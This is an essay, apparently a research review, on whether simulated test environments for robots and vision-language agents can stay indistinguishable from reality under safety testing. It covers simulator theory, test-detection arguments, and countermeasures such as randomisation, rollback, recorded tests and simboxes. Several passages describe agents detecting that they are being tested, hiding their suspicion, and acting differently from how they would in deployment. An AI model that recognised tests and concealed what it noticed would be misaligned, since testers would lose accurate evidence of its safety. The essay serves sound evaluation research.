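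Limited variety can also spoil a test even if no agent detects the simulation. If a library holds 10,000 kitchens picked at random, there is about a 90% chance that it lacks a hazard found in one kitchen in 100,000. Omitting that hazard barely changes a discriminator's accuracy, but it could be the hazard the testers needed to include.

*Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, 2009) proved a more general result. The original can be any function that assigns a number to each input, however complex. For any class of observers, such as all circuits with at most *s* logic gates, and any tolerance ε, there is a simulator that no observer in the class can tell from the original with an advantage greater than ε. The simulator's size is *s* multiplied by a polynomial in 1/ε, so it is only moderately more complex than the observers.

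One of their proofs builds the simulator step by step:

1. Start with a crude simulator.
2. Look for an observer in the class that can tell it from the original.
3. Use that observer's own output as a small correction to the simulator.
4. Repeat until no observer in the class succeeds.

Each correction in effect builds into the simulator the skill of an observer that could tell it from reality. It also removes at least a fixed amount of error, so the process ends after about 1/ε² rounds.

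But Trevisan and colleagues also proved that, for some originals, an observer with moderately more computing power than the simulator can tell the simulation from the original by a wide margin, however the builder designs the simulator.

The general theorem is hard to apply to camera images. Trevisan and colleagues extend it to generating samples from a distribution, but the simulator's size includes a factor that grows as 2 to the power *k*, where *k* is the number of bits by which the distribution falls short of complete randomness. If an image file of a million bits typically compresses without loss to half its size, *k* is at least 500,000 and the guarantee is worthless. If the imitation can be less varied than the original, a stored library of real samples is again an easier solution. A library can fool an observer that only watches, but an embodied agent also acts. If it has ten possible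 actions at each of twenty moments, there are 10²⁰ sequences of actions, so a simulator cannot store a recording for each and has to compute its responses.

Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, describe "supersimulators", which fool observers much larger than themselves. In one example, a simulator of size *s* keeps the advantage of every observer up to size *s*¹⁰⁰ below 0.1. This is compatible with the limit from 2009 because they prove only that each original has such a simulator at some size below a fixed ceiling, not at every size. For inputs of *n* bits, the ceiling in this example is *n* to the power 10³⁰⁰. The originals are also much simpler than video, since each one only attaches a yes or no to a random input. A simulator therefore doesn't always have to be larger than the observers it fools, but nobody could use this result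 to plan a simulator.

### Cheap generators that no efficient observer can catch

Cryptographers depend on an even more one-sided contest. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. A generator that turns 128 random bits into a million can produce at most 2¹²⁸ different strings, a tiny fraction of all strings of that length, so the TV between its output and true randomness is almost 1. An observer with unlimited computing could try every seed and check whether any produces the string it was given. At a billion billion seeds per second, this would take about ten trillion years. Under standard assumptions, every observer with a realistic amount of computing does barely better than chance at telling the output from true randomness, although the generator runs quickly on an ordinary computer. These assumptions remain unproven, and the main evidence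 for them is that large families of attacks have failed.

*The Argument* conjectures that checking one inconsistency is easier than constructing a consistent scenario. With pseudorandom generators, however, detecting an imitation can be far harder than producing it. So if detecting an imitation is easier than producing it for simulated kitchens, the reason must be specific to kitchens and simulators.

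Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, applied this idea to neural networks. Assuming that a particularly simple kind of pseudorandom generator exists, they constructed shallow generator networks of modest size whose output is hard to tell from the target. No discriminator network can do so if its size is polynomial (growing no faster than some fixed power of the generator's size) and its output doesn't change too sharply with its input. Yet the generator's output stays far from the target in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. This holds even when another small network could reproduce the target perfectly. In a supporting experiment, they trained a discriminator on the output of one such construction, and it failed to tell that output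 from uniform randomness. They acknowledge that a better-trained discriminator might have succeeded.

So a generator can fool every efficient discriminator without having learned the distribution. A safety tester could still get valid rates of unsafe actions from a simulator that is statistically very different from reality, because a policy's actions result from a limited computation on what it observes. If the policy and the program that scores it are together no more powerful than the observers that the simulator fools, the rate of unsafe actions in simulation can differ from the real rate by at most ε. A larger gap would let those observers distinguish the simulator from reality. This bound is too loose for rare failures. If ε is 0.001, a policy that causes an accident in one real job in 10,000 might never cause one in the simulator.

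A tester can't expect a proof that an agent can't detect a simulation, either. Chen and colleagues showed that any proof that a suitable generator fools even quite restricted discriminators would either rely on unproven assumptions or settle questions that complexity theorists have failed to answer for decades.

### How far the analogy holds for testing agents

In a GAN, both networks keep learning, whereas a simulator's tester usually faces a frozen policy and can run it thousands of times, changing the simulator between runs. This gives the tester an advantage, but as the cup example illustrated, changes that fool one frozen discriminator don't necessarily bring the generator closer to reality. Arjovsky and Bottou found that new discriminators quickly learned to detect the output of generators that had trained against a different discriminator. Similarly, the next version of an agent may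 detect a simulator that fooled the previous one. Once the builders release a simulator and stop changing it, the advantage shifts to later agents, which can train on it.

A GAN's discriminator learns from examples labelled real or generated. An agent might have no labels, or might have seen only reality or only the simulator. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests how much this could matter. It studies an abstract detector of false outputs. If the detector learns only from correct examples, its task is as hard as identifying exactly which language they come from, which is impossible for many collections of languages. Detection is always possible in the long run if the detector also gets incorrect statements labelled as such. An agent that has seen only reality is in a similar position to the detector that has only correct examples,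 though the comparison is loose because the theorem is about formal languages and assumes unlimited learning time.

Robot training can supply the labels indirectly. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, trained a robot arm to push a T-shaped block into position using camera images. A policy trained on 50 real demonstrations succeeded in 10 of 20 real trials. When the team added simulated demonstrations, the best policy succeeded in 19 of 20. Using probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, they found that the high-performing policies had learned to distinguish simulation from reality. This helped because the two environments had different physics and called for different actions. When the simulated images matched the target environment perfectly, performance fell because the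 policies could no longer distinguish the two. Giving the policies an explicit label for the environment improved performance.

Developers who mix real and simulated data to make a robot more capable may therefore also make it able to tell the two apart. Wei and colleagues studied only one task, and a policy that recognises its training simulator may not recognise a different one used for testing. Still, a robot may have been trained on both kinds of data even if nobody set out to teach it the difference.

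The generator in a GAN also learns from the discriminator's score for every sample and from gradients that show how changing the sample would change the score. A robot policy outputs only actions, so it could detect a flaw in the simulator and still act as usual, giving testers no reason to fix it. Testers can ask a VLM what flaws it detected, but if it conceals them, they may conclude that the simulator is good enough. Testers with access to a policy's internals can get a more direct signal from probes, though these show only that information about a flaw is present, not that the policy acts on it.

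Without a report or a probe, the tester has to infer from the policy's behaviour whether it classifies its environment as simulated, which is slow. Detecting that a repair to the simulator has changed the rate of some behaviour from 50% to 49%, at two standard errors, takes about 20,000 rollouts with each version. Even then, the tester learns only that the repair changed something, while a GAN's generator can learn how to change each pixel. Researchers have begun to automate the search for more realistic tests of language models, but those models produce text that can reveal suspicion of a test.

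### Imitating a world known only from samples

A pseudorandom generator imitates complete randomness, which has an exact definition, while a simulator imitates a physical world that no one has fully described. The simulator's builders know many physical laws, but they learn details such as what kitchens contain and how people behave in them from a limited number of recordings.

*Generative Models of Huge Objects* (Hu, Livni-Navon and Reingold, 2023) studies a version of this problem in which a learner can examine a single enormous object, such as a network with exponentially many connections, only through random samples. The learner has to build a model whose output a given class of observers cannot distinguish from the object. Some tasks that are well understood for pseudorandomness are impossible in this setting. The paper's methods generally require an efficient way to learn which observer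 in the class would catch the current model. This may be the hardest condition for a tester to meet when the agent is silent.

Hu and colleagues also require some models to be "truthful", meaning that everything they generate has a certain global property. For a function that gives 0 or 1 for each input, the property might be the total number of ones. No efficient observer could check that total exactly, because it would have to read every value. But a generator that draws each value independently will usually get the total wrong, so Hu and colleagues found an efficient way to coordinate the values. A simulated building poses a similar problem. The generator can't invent each room independently, because the rooms have to fit together whichever way the robot walks through them.

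*Sample Amplification* (2019) shows that a generator can slightly enlarge a set of real samples, such as recordings, without detection, even when it has too few to learn the distribution. Given *n* real samples from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in *d* dimensions, it can add about *n*/√*d* more before an observer could reliably tell the enlarged set from an entirely real one. With 10,000 real samples in 10,000 dimensions, it can add about 100, or 1%. This guarantee holds against observers with unlimited computing power, so weaker observers might accept more. Simulators also start with knowledge of physics that this generator lacks. But the result suggests that more computing power cannot fully replace real data when the observer is strong.

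### A robot's computer and a data centre

If a simulator escapes detection because the observer has limited computing power, then the hardware available to each of them matters. A mobile robot's computer has to run on a battery and keep up with the robot's movements, while a simulator can run in a data centre. Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot's computer draws 100 watts and the tester devotes 100 kilowatts to one simulated world. With equally efficient chips, the simulator can do 1,000 times as much computing per second.

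Whether 1,000 times the robot's compute is enough depends on the construction. The step-by-step method of Trevisan and colleagues needs about 1/ε² corrections, each taking roughly as much compute as running one observer. Ignoring constants, and assuming the method works for video, 1,000 times the robot's compute would reduce ε to about 0.03, and the robot could tell simulation from reality with at most about 52% accuracy. In the construction of Arora and colleagues, the generator's size grows with the square of the discriminator's. Fooling a discriminator with a billion parameters would then take a generator at least a billion times its size, so a factor of 1,000 would be far too small. Both figures are upper limits on what a simulator needs, so the true requirement could be lower.

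The simulator can keep its advantage even if a company trains a policy in a data centre before loading it onto the robot, because the theorems about circuits cover every observer of a given size, however much computing went into designing it. The advantage shrinks if the robot sends its images to a large model in a data centre, as a robot directed by a VLM may do, because the observer's computing budget is then closer to the simulator's.

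Testers can gain an advantage by running the simulation slower than real time. If the policy runs entirely in software, the simulator can pause it between frames and spend a minute computing one second of simulated time. It can't do this when the test includes a physical robot with its own clock. The extra computing time also adds up over thousands of rollouts. In addition, a generator has to produce the whole scene, while an observer may need to examine only a small part of it.

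Theory therefore doesn't predict a general winner between simulators and agents. The outcome depends on how much computing power the simulator has relative to the agent and how small the tester needs to keep the agent's advantage in telling simulation from reality. It also depends on how much real data the builders have, whether the agent trained in both simulation and reality, how much of what the agent notices reaches the tester, and which side was updated last.

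## The argument that smarter agents pull ahead, and the replies

Pseudorandom generators show that an imitation can take little computation to produce and still be practically impossible to detect. Anyone who expects agents to outpace simulators therefore needs a reason specific to simulated worlds, and the usual one is consistency. A simulated kitchen has to be consistent with itself and with everything the agent already knows about kitchens. Vojta Kovařík, who also wrote about strategic behaviour in tests, and Tomáš argue in a 2026 online post that as scenarios grow more complex, the difficulty of keeping them consistent probably grows faster than the difficulty of telling them from reality.

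The argument has five premises:

1. Richer tasks involve more facts.
2. Each fact has to agree with the other facts and with what the agent already knows.
3. Possible conflicts grow faster than facts. Among *n* facts there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 facts make 4,950 pairs and 1,000 facts make 499,500.
4. More capable agents notice a larger share of the conflicts.
5. Simulator builders remove conflicts more slowly than richer tasks and sharper agents add noticeable ones.

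Suppose one in every 10,000 pairs of facts conflicts, and an agent notices a tenth of these conflicts. In a world of 100 facts, it has about a 5% chance of noticing at least one. In a world of 1,000 facts, the chance is over 99%. To bring the chance back to 5%, the builders would have to make conflicts about 100 times rarer, or 200 times rarer if the agent has learned to notice a fifth of them.

A robot running a household for a week encounters more facts than one wiping a table, and those facts should be consistent with each other. These first two premises are hard to dispute, but doubts start with the third.

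### How quickly conflicts multiply

Most pairs of facts are unrelated. The colour of a mug does not constrain the weight of a door. If each fact constrains ten others however large the world is, 100 facts make 500 pairs that can conflict and 1,000 facts make 5,000, so the number of possible conflicts between pairs grows only in proportion to the number of facts. Three or more facts can also conflict jointly when no two of them do, which raises the count.

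A more serious problem for the premise is that a world computed from one underlying state is consistent by construction. A physics engine stores a mug's position once and calculates every camera view and contact force from it, so adding cameras can't produce conflicting views of where the mug is. *SimFoundry* (2026) builds test scenes like this by converting each video of a real place into a list of objects with shapes, sizes and positions. The simulator calculates everything else from that list.

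Such a world can still conflict with what the agent knows about reality. If the engine slightly miscalculates how water flows, the water will look wrong from every angle. But this error lies in one rule, so a builder can fix every scene that uses the rule by correcting it once.

Simulators also usually start from a designed state with no past, so the designer has to invent traces of a history and make them consistent. In a real kitchen, the worn floor and the half-empty jars are consistent because a single history produced both. Scenes rebuilt from recordings of real places avoid much of this work because those places have a history.

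Counting pairs makes more sense for worlds that builders assemble or generate piece by piece. A generative world model usually keeps no separate record of where objects are, so it has to learn consistency from examples. Some simulators combine generation with conventional simulation. *RoboRender* (2026) takes a scene's geometry from a conventional simulator and uses a video model to add the surfaces, reflections and lighting. In tests of VLM-directed robots, a physics engine may compute the kitchen while a person or a language model writes the household's messages separately, so the messages can contradict both the kitchen and each other.

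### What an oddity is worth

Whether more capable models recognise tests more often has to be measured. If they do, one part of the gain is limited. An agent that notices a tenth of the existing conflicts can become at most ten times better at noticing them, while builders can make conflicts rarer without a comparable limit. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that learns more about the world may also see conflicts in details that previously meant nothing to it.

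Noticing oddities also helps an agent only if it knows how common they are in reality, where clocks stop and labels have misprints too. Suppose a simulated hour contains six noticeable oddities on average and a real hour contains four, all occurring independently. An agent that counts six in an hour should raise its odds of being in a simulation by only about half. Even if it knows both averages, it needs about eleven hours of observation to reach an AUROC of 0.98. If it wrongly believes that reality contains almost no oddities, it will conclude much sooner that it is in a simulation, but it will also conclude this on many real jobs.

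More capable agents will probably estimate these rates better, because they tend to learn from more real data. This supports the fourth premise, though the reason is better estimates rather than sharper eyesight.

### Whether builders fall behind

The same advances improve both agents and simulators, although the fifth premise treats them as separate projects. A model that knows kitchens well enough to notice a mistake in a simulated one can also help check the simulation. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* applies this idea to language models, using extra compute to refine each step of a simulated situation with feedback from a copy of the model under test.

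How well such checking works depends on how subtle the conflicts are. Suppose the copy has a 50% chance of spotting a conflict each time it looks. Ten independent checks would miss about one in 1,000 such conflicts. If it has only a 1% chance of spotting subtler conflicts, ten checks would miss about 90% of them. A world that began with 1,000 of these subtler conflicts would still contain about 900, and the agent would notice about nine of them during the test. The method also relies on the copy reporting what it notices, and on builders repairing one conflict without creating another.

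Besides slowing a simulation down, builders can save its state at intervals. If a flaw appears, they can return both the simulation and the policy's memory to an earlier save and generate a different continuation, so the policy keeps no record of the flaw. Like slowing the simulation, this rollback works only if the policy runs in software.

A commenter on the post by Vojta and Tomáš suggested that rollback could make it possible to create convincing tests with little effort. Someone replied that this could work in principle, but doubted that it would take little effort for complex situations. They expected a smart model to notice flaws all the time, some involving events from much earlier, and sometimes to become suspicious without the testers knowing why.

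Catching flaws early greatly reduces the work needed to produce a clean rollout. Suppose each step of a 500-step rollout has a 1% chance of introducing a flaw. Testers who catch every flaw immediately redo about five steps in total. If they discover flaws only at the end and have to start again each time, they need about 150 attempts to get one clean rollout.

Rollback may also remove the expression of suspicion without removing its cause. The scoring instructions in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* count any sign that the model suspects a test, even one that a retry later removed, on the grounds that the model may have the same suspicion in the new branch and choose not to mention it. Rollback can bias the results too. If careful policies look around more and so find more flaws, testers will discard careful behaviour more often than careless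 behaviour, and the measured accident rate will be too high.

The argument gives good reason to expect trouble in long tests with piecemeal worlds and knowledgeable agents, but its fifth premise is still a guess. Several proposals accept that a simulator will have flaws and try to make them matter less, so that simulators don't have to keep pace with agents.

### Randomising the simulator

Domain randomisation varies a simulator so widely that reality may look like one more variation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained neural networks to locate objects on a table using crude simulated images, with no attempt at realism. They randomised the camera position, lights and clutter in each image, and covered every surface with a random flat colour, gradient or checker pattern. On 480 real webcam images, the networks located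 objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, which was accurate enough for a robot to grasp objects amid clutter. The error on simulated images was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so real images were still harder for the networks.

Robotics researchers now randomise much more than a simulation's appearance. *SimVLA* (2026) trains a mobile robot in simulated kitchens while varying contact friction, joint response and the robot's starting point, as well as scenery and lighting. *X2Real* (2026) randomises a test suite instead of training data, so that policies can't score well by fitting one fixed simulation. Instead of randomising everything, its builders calibrated the simulated arms to match the positions of real arms to within millimetres.

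A safety test needs a simulator that resembles reality, and a simulator can cover the full range of real conditions without resembling them. Suppose real floors have a narrow range of friction, and a simulator draws evenly from a range ten times as wide that includes it. Nine in ten simulated floors then fall outside the real range, and if real floors are also spread evenly over their range, the total variation distance (TV) between simulated and real floors is 0.90. If the simulator does this independently for three properties, only one simulated world in 1,000 is realistic in all three. An agent that found itself in such a world could not be certain it was deployed, because the simulator sometimes produces them too, but the odds that it was in reality would rise a thousandfold.

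The networks that Tobin and colleagues trained couldn't have used this difference, since they had never learned which tables were real. A VLM that has learned from millions of photographs might use it. Training a policy to work in both simulation and reality doesn't make it treat them as the same, as Wei and colleagues found with their block-pushing robot. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) reports that probes could identify which of two training environments a policy was in with nearly 100% accuracy, though in some cases both environments were simulators, with one standing in for reality. When the researchers penalised policies for representing the two environments differently, the policies performed worse.

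Wide randomisation also reduces a policy's skill. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that a policy trained across very different simulated physics settings may favour actions that are safe in all of them, and so behave too conservatively on the real robot. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found that the best range of randomisation depends on both the task and the learning algorithm, so developers have to find it by trial and error.

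Real measurements can narrow the ranges. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) lists several methods that do this, some using new robot trials and others a fixed set of recordings. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to prefer them. If a developer draws evenly from *N* candidate simulators, the known limit on how much performance a policy loses in reality grows as *N*³ log *N*. Going from 10 candidates to 100 makes that limit 2,000 times looser, though the actual loss may be far smaller. This guarantee may not apply to most robots, which usually move continuously. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026), the known results assume a finite set of possible actions. Bringing the ranges closer to reality also requires builders to measure the world accurately, which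 randomisation was meant to avoid.

The main objection is that builders can randomise only the differences they foresee. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) shows how leaving one out can lower a policy's success rate. The researchers trained an excavator policy while varying the soil, the obstacles and the camera, then retrained it with one of these held fixed. In simulated trials, success fell below 70% when either the soil or the obstacles were fixed, and to about 80% when the camera was. These researchers knew what they had left out, but a builder who overlooked such a property could not discover the mistake by testing in the randomised simulator, because every version of it would share the same mistake.

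### Matching the robot's sensors to the simulator

Developers can also degrade a robot's real inputs to match the simulator's. If a simulator produces convincing video only at low resolution, the deployed robot's camera can supply low-resolution video too. Passing two streams of data through the same filter can never increase the total variation distance (TV) between them, and usually reduces it.

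Robotics researchers already make adjustments of this kind to help policies work outside simulation. *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies* (2026) added sensor noise and edge errors to simulated depth images, which record how far away each point is, to make them more like real data. On the real robot, it cropped out everything beyond the work area, so the policy never saw the rest of the room and the simulator didn't have to reproduce it.

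Vojta and Tomáš accept that degrading real data works in principle, but point out that it deliberately makes the AI less capable. The restriction also has to be permanent, because if developers degrade the data only during tests, the robot will be able to tell from the better data that it has been deployed. A company would therefore have to forgo better cameras until its simulator could match them, which would be hard to sustain if competitors used them.

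Some data can't be degraded because the agent needs it to do its task. A robot that chops vegetables next to a person, for example, has to see that person's fingers clearly. The filter has to leave this information intact, so any flaw in how the simulator renders fingers stays visible to the robot.

A related proposal is to add simulator-like flaws to the data of deployed robots, so that a flaw no longer indicates a test. According to the same post, this very likely wouldn't work, because developers can add only the flaws they have thought of. Glitches in a self-driving car's sensor data might also make it crash.

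### Tests built from recorded situations

A test built from a recording needs less invented content. The evidence that this helps comes mainly from language models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared simulated deployments of GPT-5.2 with real use on three measures of evaluation awareness. All three rates in simulation were within 2.6 times the rate in real use, much closer than in traditional hand-written tests. A difference of that size could still affect behaviour, and the comparison covers only one model.

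A robot soon does something that isn't in its recording, and the simulator has to take over. Testers can keep the simulated part short by starting it just before the decision they care about. This works when a robot is about to put a knife in a toy box, but not when a mistake develops over an afternoon.

One recording can also yield many scenes. *ReShoot* (2026) re-renders recorded demonstrations with different colours and surroundings while keeping the robot's original movements. In one task, a policy trained only on the original recordings failed in all 21 real trials after the scene's appearance changed, while a policy that also trained on re-rendered versions succeeded in 9. This suggests that re-rendering preserved the relationship between what the robot saw and what it did. Because *ReShoot* used the scenes for training, the result doesn't show that a policy would mistake them for real.

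The cost depends on who is testing. A company with robots in thousands of homes already has suitable recordings, though its customers' privacy may limit their use, but an outside institute may have to stage everything itself. Recordings also include few rare accidents and nothing from jobs that robots don't do yet. The people in them were reacting to an older robot, so the recordings don't show how people would react to a newer one that moves faster or asks more questions.

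Of the countermeasures they consider, Vojta and Tomáš find tests on real data and real tasks the most promising. But they think such tests can be only so realistic, because testers have to disconnect the agent's actions from their real consequences, and the world may have changed since the original event. Testers can hide where the recording ends and the staging begins with modest effort for simple tasks, but for complex ones this may require as much staging as they saved by using the recording.

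### Real hardware with the harm removed

Testers who use a real robot in a real room don't have to simulate light, friction or sensor noise. They only have to replace the source of harm, as *HazardArena* did with its mannequin and its power strip. The best substitutes differ from the original only in ways the robot can't sense before it acts. A power strip disconnected from the mains can look the same as a live one, but a mannequin only roughly resembles a baby. Once the robot has acted, it may be obvious that no harm occurred, so testers should end the rollout there or erase the robot's memory of it.

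Physical tests are slow. At the rate Ma and colleagues cite, an accident that happens once in 10,000 rollouts would take about 400 hours to appear, on average. The survey *World Models* (2026) says that training on real hardware avoids the gap between simulation and reality but is practical only where hardware is accessible and failures are manageable. The same restriction applies to testing, where the most important failures are also the hardest to manage.

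Even real hardware doesn't give testers an exact copy of deployment. *Learning to Fold* (2026), by a prizewinner in a robot folding competition, describes overlaying live camera images on the organisers' recordings to align the two setups. It reports that reproducing the evaluation setup exactly still seemed impossible, even on the same hardware. This is a problem for anyone who needs the laboratory to match the home. But it also means that real workplaces differ from one another, so an agent can't treat every small departure from its earlier experience as a sign of a test.

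A version of the objection to degrading sensors applies here too, because the danger is sometimes inseparable from the task. Testers can unplug a power strip, but they can't make a surgical robot's task safe without replacing the patient, whom the robot observes throughout the operation.

### Limiting what the agent knows

A more radical proposal leaves the simulator unrealistic and restricts what the agent knows. *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) describes "simboxes", closed worlds in which artificial agents grow up, cooperate, compete and die. The worlds are historical or fantasy settings without advanced technology, and their inhabitants have no words or concepts for computing or simulation. The agents' senses develop to suit the simulated physics. Cannell argues that an agent raised in a cartoon world would have no more reason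 to accept our world as real than we would have to accept one with four spatial dimensions.

This would defeat the consistency argument because the agent would lack the knowledge of reality that the second premise assumes. Even if the TV distance between the simbox and the real world were 1, the agent couldn't use the difference because it would know only the simbox. The simbox must still be interesting enough to reveal the agent's character. Cannell substitutes magic for technology so that an agent can acquire great power and then choose between dying to save the other inhabitants and ruling in a way that harms them.

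Cannell's biggest worry about world design is religion. An agent that believes in a judgement after death has a selfish reason to behave well, even if it has never noticed a flaw in its world, so testers couldn't be sure its good conduct was sincere. He therefore wants worlds whose belief systems don't include divine judgement of altruism, though he concedes that, judging by human history, belief in such judgement arises easily. A perfect simulator wouldn't solve this problem, because the agent's suspicion of being tested would come from its religion rather than from any difference between the simulation and reality.

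He also concedes in a footnote that a superintelligence might work out roughly what the outside world is like from a single short lifetime. He expects this to take something like the computing power of a whole civilisation, which testers would notice, and he considers such a system irrelevant to the human-level AI he expects to come first.

The greater difficulty is that people wouldn't use the same agent that was tested in the simbox. Cannell mainly wants to test designs for minds, and developers would retrain a successful design outside the box, with access to human knowledge. The test is informative only if an agent's values depend more on its design than on its training data, yet Cannell says that training data completely constrains what a realistic agent can do. If data matters that much for abilities, it may matter for values too. Current VLMs make the problem worse, because much of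 what makes them useful for directing robots comes from human text and images, which are full of references to computers, simulations and tests.

A milder version leaves the agent's general knowledge alone and limits what it learns about each job. The agent would get only the information it needs, in both tests and deployment, so testers would have fewer facts to invent. Vojta and Tomáš think this is worth trying, but expect developers under time pressure to grant whatever a deployed agent asks for. They also doubt it can work where it matters most, because the most important tasks tend to need the most information. A robot can fetch a cup without knowing whose house it is in, but one that looks after an elderly person has to know their medicines, habits and visitors, and a tester would have to make all those details consistent.

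## How generated worlds work and how fast their errors shrink

Whether simulator builders can keep up with better agents depends partly on how fast they can reduce errors. Generative world models are worth examining because developers keep releasing new ones. Concerns about consistency also apply to them most, since nothing guarantees that a mug will still be on the shelf when a robot looks away and then back.

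### From one frame to the next

Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, built a world model small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. It generates the camera view of a two-armed robot one frame at a time:

1. An encoder network compresses the camera image into a small grid of numbers, called a latent.
2. A prediction network receives the latents of the most recent frames, the robot's commands, and a grid of random noise in the place of the next frame.
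3. Guided by the history and the commands, this network turns the noise into a latent for the next frame.
4. A decoder network converts that latent into an image, which the policy receives as its camera view.
5. The new latent joins the history, the policy issues its next command, and the cycle starts again.

The prediction network learns from recorded robot video and the matching commands. Training adjusts the network until its predicted latents are close to the recorded ones, without using equations for mass or friction. Because the network starts from noise, it can produce several futures from the same history, which is correct when, for example, a rope might fall in several ways.

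*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that Genie, Google DeepMind's family of world models, also draws each step from a learned distribution of possible futures instead of applying a physical model. Genie learns its own action codes from video, and these have consistent effects but don't correspond directly to physical actions. Testing a robot policy requires a model that responds to motor commands, which has to be trained on recordings of robots.

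### Why errors build up

During training, the model predicts each frame from real frames, but in use it soon relies on its own earlier predictions, including their mistakes. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) notes that generating a world frame by frame is generally harder than generating an entire video, because inaccuracies tend to accumulate.

A simple formula shows how much depends on what happens to old errors:

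error in the next frame = *a* × (error in this frame) + *b*

Here *b* is the new error that each frame adds, and *a* is the share of the existing error that carries over. The table uses *b* = 1 and 15 frames per second.

| Carry-over *a* | After 1 second | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 14 | 78 | 100 |
| 1.00 | 15 | 150 | 900 |
| 1.01 | 16 | 345 | about 775,000 |

After one second, the three models are almost equally good. After a minute, the first has levelled off and the last has collapsed, so short clips are a poor test of long rollouts. Halving *b* would only halve every figure in the table, whereas reducing *a* from just above 1 to just below it would make a collapsing model stable.

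Wang and colleagues in effect reduced *a* by adding a little noise to the history during training, so the network learned to predict a good next frame from a slightly wrong past. They report stable video for more than ten minutes, or over 9,000 frames. Earlier models they tested on the same tasks let the robot's pose drift or lost fine detail. However, all the tasks used one type of robot and only a few kinds of object.

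Stable video can still be wrong. If the model shows a mug sliding a centimetre too far, no later step corrects it, and the policy may then miss a grasp that would have succeeded in reality. This distorts the policy's score, but it doesn't show the agent that the world is simulated, because the mug's position is plausible and the agent can't see where it should have been. An error is evidence of simulation only when it produces something that real experience rarely or never contains.

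Both kinds of error are more likely in longer tests. Ma and colleagues chained 20 to 30 generated segments to make one complete episode. If each segment had a 98% chance of keeping the events correct, only about 60% of 25-segment episodes would do so throughout.

### Why places change when the robot returns

To show a place correctly when the robot returns, the model needs the frames in which the place last appeared. Parker-Holder and Fruchter explain that Genie 3 has to access this growing history several times per second. At 24 frames per second, one minute contains 1,440 frames and an eight-hour shift contains 691,200. *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026) describes the rapid growth of stored context as a central problem for models that generate video step by step.

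Wang and colleagues keep the amount of computation constant by discarding the oldest latents once the history reaches a fixed length. Their model can therefore generate ten minutes of stable video, but it retains only the most recent part. When a place is no longer in the history, the model has to invent it again. Willison (2024), in *Genie 2*, describes an extreme case in Oasis, a generated imitation of the game Minecraft. Whenever the player looked straight up or down, the model lost the player's location and created a new world.

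When a simulator regenerates a place it has forgotten, the new version can look entirely realistic, so a measure of picture quality would miss the change. An agent can notice the change only if its memory reaches further back than the simulator's. One minute of simulator memory is enough for a policy that remembers ten seconds. A household robot that can recall in the evening where it left the keys that morning needs a simulator with a memory of the whole day.

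### From GameNGen to Genie 4

Google's GameNGen (2024) showed that a neural network could generate a playable game in real time. According to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025), its resolution was low and it could produce only the game Doom. Genie 2 followed in late 2024 with a much wider range of worlds, and Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds* gives its resolution as 360p (360 pixels high). Google DeepMind announced the newest system, Genie 4, on 27 October 2026. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model that can simulate humans, physics, and sound?* reports that it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes.

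| System | Date | Picture and speed | How long it holds together | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameNGen | 2024 | Low resolution, real time | No figure | TechTalks |
| Genie 2 | Late 2024 | 360p, slower than real time | Remembers about 10 seconds | TechTalks, Engadget |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | 720p, 24 frames per second | Consistent for a few minutes, remembers up to 1 minute | Parker-Holder and Fruchter |
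| Interactive World Simulator | 2026 | 15 frames per second | Stable for over 10 minutes | Wang and colleagues |
| Genie 4 | October 2026 | Real time, with sound | Consistent for up to 2 minutes | The Indian Express |

Picture quality and speed have clearly improved, but the trend in duration is harder to determine. The Indian Express describes Genie 4's two minutes as double the limit of Genie 3, whose developers had claimed "a few minutes". The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), citing The Verge, compares Genie 4 with a trial version of Genie 3, which may explain the discrepancy. The duration has either doubled in fourteen months or hardly changed, depending on which version of Genie 3 is used as the baseline.

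An eight-hour shift is 240 times as long as Genie 4's two minutes. Memory grew sixfold in about eight months from Genie 2 to Genie 3, and at that pace a 240-fold increase would take about two years. If duration instead doubles every fourteen months, it would take more than nine years. The first rate is for memory and the second is for consistency, and each is based on only two products, so neither supports a reliable forecast.

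Genie 4 also divides the work differently, with one model from the Gemini family grounding the world's appearance and behaviour and others helping to keep events coherent, according to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*. SMARTmania's *Genie 4* says that one of them monitors the generated frames, breaks a goal into steps and checks whether each step succeeded. A supervisor like this could keep a record that a stove is on fire after the flames have left the frame history. It would be less able to track the position of every object in the kitchen, because a description in words leaves most of them out. Google DeepMind acknowledges that details and objects can still change over time, especially in longer simulations, after several complex edits or when the user moves around.

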